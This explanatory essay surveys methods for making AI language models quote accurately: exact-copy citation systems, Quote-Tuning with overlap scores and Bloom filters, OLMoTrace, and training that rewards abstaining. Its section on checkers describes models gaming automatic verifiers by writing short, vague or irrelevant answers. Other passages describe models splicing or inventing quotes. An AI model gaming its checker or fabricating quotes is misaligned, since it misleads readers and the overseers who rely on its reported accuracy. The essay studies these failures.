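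A system that copies its quotes exactly can still choose the wrong passage. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages from those papers, so it can't invent text. They tested the choice of passages on 100 pairs, each consisting of a question and a section of a paper in which they had highlighted the relevant words themselves. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of selected words that were relevant with the share of relevant words that the system selected. A small specialized model scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model scored 48.7.

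Some of that gap reflects honest disagreement. The annotators chose a single 92-character sentence from one section of about 4,700 characters, but highlighted three-quarters of the text in another. An editor choosing a quote from a long interview faces the same kind of decision.

### What copying cannot guarantee

Suppose the council's minutes contain the mayor's two sentences, and a model writes that the town treasurer said, "Nobody here wanted that." The quote passes every test so far because the treasurer's name is outside the quotation marks. GopherCite checks the page's title, but most pages quote more than one person, so the title doesn't show who said the words.

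A developer can reduce this risk by storing each statement with its speaker and date, and having the software print all three. Anthropic's feature lets developers define their own blocks of text, which the documentation recommends for transcripts. The speaker's name has to be inside the block, because Claude can read a document's title and background notes but can't cite them. But a news article may refer to the speaker only as "she", two paragraphs after her name, so the software has no speaker label to copy.

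Copying doesn't ensure fair context either. Since the model may end a quote anywhere, it can quote the mayor as saying "We will close the library" and leave out "on Sundays", which makes a weekly closure sound permanent. Systems that insert whole sentences prevent this cut, but not the splice with "I sleep fine now" from the radio interview.

Ellipses make the problem worse. Some of the handwritten examples that DeepMind used to prompt Gopher joined separate fragments of a page with an ellipsis. If a decoding rule permits that, the model can cut the mayor's two sentences down to "We [...] wanted that," which is the opposite of what she said.

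GopherCite's training was poorly suited to catching such cuts because the raters and the reward model were given only the quote and the page title, not the text that followed. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows cherry-picked quotes, and suggest that a second model could search for evidence against the claim. The checker could catch the shortened quote if it were given the sentences on either side, but it would also need the dates to catch the splice.

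The page GopherCite quotes may be wrong. If a blog falsely reports that Reyes called libraries "a luxury", GopherCite will copy the invented quote accurately. It used whatever pages Google returned, and raters were told to assume that Wikipedia, the source in their examples, was always correct. A list of approved websites would help only somewhat, since good sources contain mistakes too and no list covers every subject.

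*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were themselves AI-generated. Copying from such pages can lead to circular sourcing.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models with web search, using another model to judge them after comparing that model's verdicts with those of human annotators. About 27% of the citations pointed to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, and in about 31% the model's sentence misrepresented the page. A low rate of one fault didn't mean a low rate of the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30% and 12%. Strict copying might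 help GPT-5 a good deal, but Claude Haiku would still often copy from unsuitable sources. For quotes, the safest approach is to give the model only source records, such as the council's own recording and transcript.

Finally, a model can still invent a quote where the rule doesn't apply. The software restricts only what follows its own special marker, not text inside ordinary quotation marks. GopherCite could write in its claim that Mayor Reyes, who considers libraries "a luxury", will close hers on Sundays, and then attach her real sentence as evidence. She never said "a luxury", but the genuine quote may make the invented one more convincing. Claude can also invent quotes in the text it writes between its citations.

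A developer could apply the rule whenever the model opens an ordinary quotation mark, but this would block many song titles, slang terms and words used ironically. The model could also write, without quotation marks, that Reyes said libraries were a luxury. No rule about quotations would catch that sentence, and a writer in a hurry might add the marks later, as Vandermeersch admitted of some of his own false quotes.

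## Quote-Tuning: teaching a model to quote accurately from memory

GopherCite can quote only from pages it has retrieved, but a model without any documents can still recite the opening of the Gettysburg Address. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed Quote-Tuning to get more of this recall into ordinary answers. It trains a model to prefer answers that repeat Wikipedia word for word. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone et al., 2024) argues that this makes answers easier to verify, because a program can find the copied passages in a trusted source and leave readers less to check.

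Quote-Tuning defines "quote" more broadly than journalism does, counting any stretch of at least 25 characters that also appears in Wikipedia, whether or not anybody said it. In the published examples, the copied text runs into the model's own words without quotation marks, which the BBC and EBU's guide lists as a fault in itself.

### The overlap score

The method relies on a score called QUIP, which Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, had introduced a year earlier. It measures how much of a text x appears verbatim in a chosen collection of documents, the corpus C:

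QUIP(x) = number of 25-character sequences in x that appear in C / number of 25-character sequences in x

Suppose the corpus contains Mayor Reyes's statement to the council, "We will close the library on Sundays." The sentence has 37 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so it contains 13 overlapping sequences of 25 characters, starting at characters 1 through 13. All 13 are in the corpus, so the score is 100%. The altered version, "We have to close the library on Sundays.", has 40 characters and 16 sequences. Only the last six, which start at or after the space before "close", are in the corpus, so the score is 6/16, or 37.5%.

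The gap nearly disappears in longer quotes. A fact-checker would reject a genuine 400-character quote with "not" inserted in the middle, but it scores about 93% because the sequences on either side still match. A fact-checker would also reject a quote spliced from two genuine 200-character passages from different years, which scores about 94%.

Weller and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 Wikipedia articles, which averaged 99.9%, and on 1,000 documents from a general collection, which averaged 17%. They also checked model answers by hand, in groups of 50. Of the answers scoring below 25%, 20% were hallucinations, compared with 6% of those scoring above 75%. More overlap went with fewer hallucinations, but three in 50 answers is still a lot for a magazine.

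### Looking up millions of sequences

Quote-Tuning scores 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions. If each answer has about 500 characters, this requires roughly 300 million lookups, so each one must be very fast. The researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are in a set.

The filter is a long row of bits, all zero at first. A hash function turns any text into a position in the row. To store a sequence, the program runs several hash functions on it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to one. To look up a sequence, it runs the same functions and checks the bits at those positions. If any bit is zero, the sequence was never stored, and if all are one, it probably was. A lookup takes the same number of steps for a corpus of any size.

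"Probably" is necessary because other sequences may have set the same bits. Suppose "We will close the library" sets bits 3, 8 and 14, and another sequence sets bits 5, 9 and 21. A third sequence whose positions are 3, 9 and 21 will pass the test even though nobody stored it. With n stored sequences, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of such a false positive is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For 14 bits per sequence and ten hash functions, this comes to 0.12%.

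In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built a filter like this for the Pile, a large public collection of training text. It took up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the text's size. Checking a document took 0.015 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for an ordinary full-text search. On newspaper articles written after the Pile, the false positive rate was 0.07%.

To save space, they stored only non-overlapping blocks of 50 characters. A passage is certain to contain a whole block only if it has at least 99 characters, so this version can miss a genuine quote of 15 words. The filter for the QUIP score uses shorter sequences, which match by coincidence more often. In a large sample of the Pile, 7.5% of 25-character sequences also occurred elsewhere, compared with 1.6% of 50-character ones.

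For quotes, coincidental matches matter more than hash errors, which hardly affect the score of a long passage. Even at 50 characters, the new articles shared the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" with the Pile. A person could judge such a match by looking at the page, but the filter stores only bits, so it can't show the page. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model for writing program code, therefore lets users run a quick check with a Bloom filter and then look for the source in a full search index.

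### Training on the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from Natural Questions, one of the sets used to test GopherCite. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes 32 answers, with some randomness.
2. A program calculates how much each answer overlaps with Wikipedia.
3. The program picks two answers whose scores differ by more than ten percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If several pairs qualify, it takes the pair with the highest average score.
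4. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other.

No human rates the answers. The researchers used the model's own answers as the preferred ones, rather than passages from Wikipedia, because they fit the question better and earlier research had found that this kind of training works best on text the model produced itself. The rule about length keeps answers from shrinking. Without it, they averaged 106 tokens instead of 118.

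The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the pairs, without the separate reward model that GopherCite needed. For a question q, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(P(a|q) / P₀(a|q)) − log(P(b|q) / P₀(b|q)) ] )

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. At the start, the two models are identical, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the term in brackets becomes log 4. With β at 0.05, the value used for the main model, the loss falls to about 0.659.

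The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so a false answer that copies more of Wikipedia's phrasing ranks above a true one that copies less.

### How much quoting increased

The main experiments used two small versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one trained for chat and one that simply continues text. The table gives the average overlap with Wikipedia, in percent:

| Task | Original model | Prompt to rely on Wikipedia | Best of 32 answers | Quote-Tuning |
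|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| ELI5 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing Wikipedia articles | 25.7 | Not tested | 47.9 | 59.2 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in quoting of up to 130%, comes from the last row. There, the model had to continue a Wikipedia passage from its first 32 tokens, the task most naturally suited to copying Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the relative increase was 56%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers did nearly as well without training, but it requires generating 32 answers each time. Quote-Tuning also raised the overlap of three other models by 10 to 15 points.

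The quality of the answers changed little. They became slightly more similar to the reference answers on Natural Questions and slightly less similar on ELI5. Scores on four general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The paper also reports better fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to another language model. That evidence is weak, because sentences copied from Wikipedia are predictable to a model that has learned Wikipedia, however well they answer the question.

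Quote-Tuning raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5%. One question was who said that insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results. The original model replied that people often attribute the quote to Albert Einstein. After Quote-Tuning, the model added that it was unclear whether he had said or written it.

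Another example is less encouraging. When asked where the saying "monkey's uncle" comes from, the tuned model gave an answer that scored 52.9%. The answer said the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, though the Wikipedia passage supplied as the reference explains it in the first sentence.

### A limit on what tuning can recall

Quote-Tuning can reward a quote only if it appears in at least one of the 32 answers. If each token of a 25-token quote has a probability of 0.9, the chance of an exact copy is about 7% in one answer and about 91% across 32. At 0.5 per token, the chance across 32 answers is about one in a million. The method can therefore make a model more reliable on quotes it can already reproduce occasionally, but it can't teach the model quotes it never learned.

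The score might not favor an exact copy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a few long matches from many short ones, so an answer full of stock phrases can score higher than one with a complete quote.

These early results came from models that developers have long since replaced, and later researchers have worked on related problems. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, studies whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of short facts without documents. It marks each answer right or wrong, which would suit quotes better than scoring partial overlap, provided the answer key came from source records.

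### OLMoTrace

A reader can't locate the matching text from a high overlap score alone. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, highlights phrases in an OLMo model's answer that occur verbatim in the model's training data, and shows documents containing them. Ai2 also develops the OLMo models.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data using a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Passages with the same opening are therefore next to each other, like words in a dictionary. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.

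The search is useful even if the data doesn't contain the whole phrase. Suppose an answer contains "close the library on Mondays" and the data has only the mayor's version. The search ends where the Mondays phrase would be, and one of the two neighboring entries shares the longest opening with it of any entry in the data. If that entry is "close the library on Sundays", the match stops after "on". OLMoTrace runs one such search from every token in the answer, many in parallel, and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

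It then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each match it fetches up to ten documents, merges duplicates, and ranks the documents by how closely they resemble the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took on average 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. For the largest model, the index covered 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

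Some of these choices make the tool less suitable for checking quotes. A match can't continue past a full stop, so a genuine two-sentence quote and a splice both appear as two separate matches. To tell them apart, the user has to check whether both sentences come from the same place in the same document. "I sleep fine now" is short and uses common words, so OLMoTrace might not highlight it even if the mayor's radio interview is in the data. A missing highlight is therefore poor evidence that a quote is false.

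Altered quotes also cause trouble, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with program code. Renaming the variables in a passage broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared, and in longer passages the true source often no longer ranked first.

Ai2 promised full traceability back to the training data in *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of a newer model. Two days later, Willison (2025) tested this in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* by asking the model for a short biography of himself. The biography included the false claims that he worked at Anthropic and had co-founded something called co:here. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page in the training data, but that page was about someone else and so was not evidence for anything the model had claimed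 about Willison.

That is one test, but Liu and colleagues also warn users not to treat the matches as supporting evidence or citations, or as the cause of the output. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage it hasn't seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which models completed some texts word for word even though those exact texts were not in their training data.

### Why the training data has to be open

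OLMoTrace works only if its operator has the model's entire training data. Ai2 publishes this data for its OLMo models, but most companies don't. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (November 2026) describe what model makers publish about their data as usually "a claim you have to take on faith". Their project, Apache Sourcelume, offers a standard format for recording which datasets went into a model, but it doesn't check whether the records are true. Marone and Van Durme suggest that a company could release a Bloom filter of its training data without revealing the documents. Outsiders could then test whether a passage was probably in the data, but they couldn't see the page it came from.

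For checking quotes, though, the training data may be the wrong thing to search. Searching it helps explain where a model picked up a phrase, but a checker wants to know whether the person quoted said it. A newspaper could build the same kind of index from its own recordings, transcripts and archive, and use it to check text from any model or reporter. That index would be much smaller and contain far fewer unreliable web pages.

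### Adding the speaker and the source

Even a perfect match shows only that the words exist somewhere. As with GopherCite's copied quotes, they may come from someone other than the person credited, or the page may be wrong.

An index could also store the speaker's name, the date and the occasion with each passage, and the software could approve a quote only if all of it came from one continuous statement by the named person. This would catch the quote misattributed to the town treasurer and the splice with the radio interview. A Bloom filter could do part of this by storing each sequence together with its speaker, so the same words would be different entries under "Reyes" and under the treasurer's name. Somebody would have to label the speakers correctly and handle variant spellings of their names, but a council transcript already has most of this information.

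Developers can also train a model to remember sources. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued training two small Qwen models on documents with the title added at the end. The models could then supply titles for passages they had memorized, but not for facts they put into new words. The researchers then added generated exercises that went from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title. This raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with adding titles alone.

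The simpler version might help a lot with direct quotes if the model gave the speaker and date instead of the title. The software in these experiments allowed only titles from the collection, so the model could name the wrong document but couldn't invent one. But the citation would still come from the same weights as the quote, so a checker would have to look up the citation.

### Copyright

Rewarding a model for repeating its training data creates a legal problem, because much of what people want to quote comes from copyrighted books and articles. Zhang and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly to avoid this problem, and they recommend limiting the method to trusted public sources. That limit excludes many of the interviews and books where quotes first appeared.

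Other researchers train models to copy less. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) also use DPO, but they train the model to favor a paraphrase over the memorized original. To test how this affected deliberate quoting, they asked for the openings of public-domain books and poems, and counted an answer as successful if more than half of the first 50 words matched in order. The success rate of a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 26.5% to 1.5%.

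A second version of ParaPO lets the developer turn copying on or off with an instruction. On another small model, the success rate was 27.5% with copying on, close to the original 28%, and 10.5% with it off. A switch like this could allow exact quotes where they are appropriate. But with copying on, the model still failed nearly three times out of four, even though a quote with 20 wrong words could pass the test.

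Some members of the Quote-Tuning team have also used their tool, a Bloom filter, to reduce verbatim copying rather than encourage it. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the filter finds long copied passages, and a model rewrites them until none exceeds a set length. If that fails, the system can refuse to answer. On one set of news articles, the longest passage shared with the original continuation fell from 542 characters to 54.

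This could damage legitimate quotes. The mayor's two sentences total 62 characters. If the filter included the transcript and the limit were 50 characters, the software would try to reword them. If it left the quotation marks in place, it would misquote the mayor. A publisher using both kinds of software would have to exempt quotes that someone has checked and that the publisher has permission, or a legal right, to print.

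Suppressing copying doesn't necessarily erase the text from a model's memory. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that chat models rarely reproduce books verbatim when asked, but that further training on one author's works can make them reproduce long passages, including passages by other authors. The effect depended on works the models had probably seen in their original training, such as Virginia Woolf's widely digitized books.

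### People whose words are rarely recorded

Any training method that relies on memory would do little to help a model quote Mayor Reyes accurately, because her remark about the library is unlikely to turn up in 32 attempts. Rewarding overlap could even make the problem worse, because the model can earn a high score by crediting her with phrases that many other mayors have used.

An index can help her much sooner, because a newspaper can update it without retraining a model. If the town publishes a transcript of the council meeting, the newspaper can add it to the index that evening and check her quotes the next morning. But the index won't include something she says in the corridor after the meeting if nobody records it. The checker will still have to call her, even if a reporter who heard the remark supplies notes.

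## Training a model to leave out a quote it cannot support

If nobody recorded what Mayor Reyes said in the corridor, a model writing about the council meeting should leave her remark out. The EBU's study found that chatbots seldom show such restraint. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models.

### Why guessing pays

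Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks what the mayor said, and a model has a 5% chance of guessing her words. A guess scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were one in a thousand, which is also why students bluff on exams.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but a grader following its instructions may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented facts. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

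These scores influence which models and training methods a company keeps. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in Nature. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the answers wrong but still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

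The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also produces errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. They mention town meeting notes as a likely place for such facts, which fits the Mayor Reyes example. The result doesn't explain every invention. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, yet models invent those too, perhaps because neural networks are worse than databases at storing facts.

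Later training can still reduce these errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### When a quote is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

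p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model should answer only when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and canceling pt on both sides leaves p > t, so the model's confidence must exceed the threshold.

Take a quote that the model considers 60% likely to be exact. With t at 0.5, a false quote costs one point, so printing it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points on average and the model should print it. With t at 0.75, a false quote costs three points. Printing now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should leave the quote out. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as two points, and the Nature version corrects it.)

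A magazine would want a higher threshold than either. With t at 0.95, the penalty for one false quote equals the reward for 19 good ones. A 25-token quote would then need an average probability of about 99.8% per token, which a model quoting from memory will reach mainly for famous lines.

Besides printing a quote or cutting it, a human checker can paraphrase it, which claims less and so is more likely to be correct. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the mayor's wording but 95% sure of what she meant. If a correct quote earns one point, a correct paraphrase earns half a point, and any false statement loses three points, the paraphrase earns 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 3, or about 0.33 points on average. Cutting the remark earns zero, and quoting it loses 0.6 points on average.

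Magazines also hedge, for example by saying what kind of witness a detail came from. A model quoting from memory has no witness to cite. It could write that Reyes "reportedly" said something, but nobody reported it, and readers would still expect the words in quotation marks to be exact. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers.

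According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This general rule also puts an omitted quote above an invented one. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague, with good reason. If a correct answer earned one point and no answer earned zero, a penalty of 0.01 points for a wrong answer would satisfy the ranking but still favor printing a quote with a 2% chance of being right.

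Stating the penalty affects how models behave. The Nature article tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The safeguard cuts Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61 when measured by ordinary accuracy, but raises it from 0.46 to 0.55 when the questions state a one-point penalty for errors. The other three models show the same pattern.

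An editor can use this idea by telling a chatbot to quote only if it is more than 90% sure of the wording. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

### How a familiar name can mislead a model

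A model can follow a threshold only if something inside it tracks whether it has the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. They found parts that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's.

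The researchers could change this activity artificially to make a model refuse questions about people it had learned about, or invent details about people it would otherwise have refused to discuss. They had found the signals in a model without chat training, but the same signals affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, seems to refuse by default. Internal features like the ones Ferrando and colleagues found lead it to "can't answer", and these are active whenever the model is acting as an assistant. Names in general also activate features for "unknown name". When the model recognizes a name or has the answer to a question, other features suppress both kinds and let it answer.

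This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. In one case, the model recognized an author but couldn't recall the author's papers. It should have declined to name one, but recognizing the author had switched off the refusal, and it named the wrong paper. Tracing a model's internal steps in this way works on only some prompts, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

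A quote is an extreme case of the problem, because a model can recognize a person and have learned a lot about their work without memorizing a single sentence they wrote. That could be how Rosenbaum ended up with invented quotes from Lisa Feldman Barrett, though nobody has traced what happened inside the software he used. If so, being obscure gives Mayor Reyes some protection. The people most at risk are probably those famous enough for a model to recognize but not for it to have learned their exact words, and journalists quote many such people.

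### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model is asked for a quote and gives three false versions and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so training favors abstaining, which earns 0. If the model instead gives two exact quotes, one false one and one "I don't know", the average is 0.25, and training discourages abstaining. The same reward encourages the model to abstain on quotes it can't produce and discourages it from abstaining on quotes it often gets right. If abstaining earned −1, like a wrong answer, the model would gain nothing by abstaining in the first case.

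The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Without retrieved documents, the share of wrong answers from the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Correct answers from a small Qwen model fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

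When Llama was given retrieved documents on CRAG, TruthRL training cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. With training that rewarded only correct answers, the model answered 60.3% of questions correctly, but it got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. On the hardest questions, which hardly any method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time.

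A one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so TruthRL in effect teaches a model to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That is far too lax for quotes. The researchers also tried other rewards for abstaining, which move the threshold. The table gives their results on CRAG with retrieved documents, in percent, and adds what each version would score if a wrong answer cost three points:

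| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, one-point penalty | Score, three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues prefer the middle version, which does best on their own measure. With a three-point penalty, the version that abstains most scores highest, but only slightly higher than a model that never answers. A publisher that cares more about false quotes than missing ones should therefore not simply adopt the setting that does best on a general test.

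Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which judges a whole response at once. A program looks up passages from web pages collected beforehand, and a second model compares them with the response. The response scores zero if the second model finds any contradiction and one otherwise, even if it says "I don't know".

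The all-or-nothing score strongly rewards a model for dropping doubtful claims. If an article has ten quotes, each 99% likely to be exact, and the checker catches every false one, the article has about a 90% chance of earning the point. Adding an eleventh quote that is 60% likely to be exact cuts that chance to 54%.

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models this way. In biographies written by the larger one, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Only 40.2% of the answers it gave were correct.

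Training made the model only slightly less helpful. On AlpacaEval, which uses another model to compare its answers with a competing model's, it won 53.9% of the time, down from 54.7% before training. Its average on ten tests of general ability rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2. These are good results, but about five of the 13.6 claims in an average biography were still wrong, which is too many for any magazine to print.

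### When training exploits the checker

All these methods depend on an automatic checker, because people can't read the huge number of answers that training generates. The obvious worry is that the model will learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more truthful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a "hack" as a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, then

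share accepted = share correct + share hacked

Training raises the left side of this equation. Nothing in the reward determines which term on the right goes up.

Short answers are the simplest way to exploit a checker. A response with one correct fact is 100% accurate, while one with 45 correct facts and five errors is 90% accurate. In the binary-reward experiments, only a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior kept the model from giving very short answers. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors because they made few claims.

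A model can also keep its answers long but make them vague or irrelevant. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta saw this when they tried to reward both accuracy and detail (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025). One model, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model that earns points for each verified quote could similarly fill an article about library hours with lines from the Gettysburg Address.

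The binary-reward team also trained the same Qwen3 model with VeriScore, a program that splits a response into claims and scores the share that web searches support. The rate of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, close to the 37.5% achieved with the binary reward. But the model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2 because it had learned to write general, trivially true statements. Rewarding overall quality instead, as judged by another model, raised the rate of false claims to 65.4%.

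A checker can also be too strict. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a model to grade TruthRL's answers, the trained model gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time, but it abstained on nearly everything else and, judging by its published scores, gave practically no correct answers. Presumably the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so training rarely rewarded the model for answering.

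### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to reward what the model would otherwise sacrifice. The Meta researchers count F supported claims among T claims in total, and give each properly formatted response a reward of

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each extra fact adds less than the one before. B is 1 if another model rates the response above one from the original model, and 0 if not, which discourages irrelevant facts. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. On six tests, the rate of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while the responses contained 23% more correct facts and were rated at least as helpful by the judging model.

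The binary-reward team prefers a simpler score because it leaves less room for partial credit. They also raised the penalty for drifting from the original model and stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. These steps might preserve a model's general skills but not its use of quotes, since none of those tests measures whether the model still quotes anyone.

Better checkers also help, but only partly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in training on medical and scientific questions. The checkers scored answers against lists of criteria, and a separate panel of models provided the reference verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the trained model's reward rose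 sharply, while its score from the panel improved much less and then leveled off. GPT-OSS-120B reduced the gap, but throughout training the panel kept rejecting some of the criteria that this checker had newly marked as met.

That study could measure the problem because the panel took no part in training. Wei and colleagues similarly had three different models grade TruthRL's answers, and got error rates between 18.2% and 20.2%. These similar rates make it less likely that TruthRL merely learned one grader's quirks, although three language models may well miss the same errors. An independent test for quotes would have people compare a sample with the source records and would keep their verdicts out of the reward.

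### What these experiments leave out

None of the three training experiments tested quotes specifically. TruthRL used short factual questions and a mathematics test, and the other two also scored facts in longer answers. GopherCite was more relevant, but it applied its threshold for declining only to finished answers and did not train the model to abstain.

As published, the binary reward would probably work badly for quotes, because its checker looks only for contradictions. Web pages rarely mention what someone did not say. If a model attributes an invented sentence to Lisa Feldman Barrett and the retrieved pages summarize her views, the checker may find no contradiction and give the reward. A quote checker should instead fail any quote that has no match in a source record.

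What the model learns would depend on the details of that match. Suppose the checker looks up each sentence separately and accepts a quote if it finds them all. It will reject invented sentences but accept splices. If 60% of the model's quotes are initially genuine, 5% are splices and 35% are invented, the checker accepts 65%. Training could raise the acceptance rate to 100% by replacing the invented quotes with either genuine ones or more splices, and the reward would be the same. The model's remaining errors would be in things nobody checks, as Relotius's were.

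Quotes are easier for a program to check than the facts in these experiments, because a quote has essentially one correct wording. The program can compare it directly with a transcript if it ignores harmless differences such as curly and straight quotation marks. A correct answer to a factual question can take many forms, which is probably why simple rules failed in TruthRL.

The developer would still need a large collection of transcripts, letters and books to check quotes against. A genuine quote from outside the collection would fail the check, and the model would learn to leave it out.

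## Checking quotes after the text is written: from SAFE to automated quote checkers

A program that checks quotes during training has to score even the ones it can't find. Once an article is finished, an editor can ask somebody about a quote the program can't find, so the program can leave it undecided, and a good one will do so quite often.

Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, is one of the most widely used programs for checking finished text. DeepMind built it to check facts in general, not quotes, but many later checkers borrow its steps or try to fix them.

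### How SAFE checks an answer

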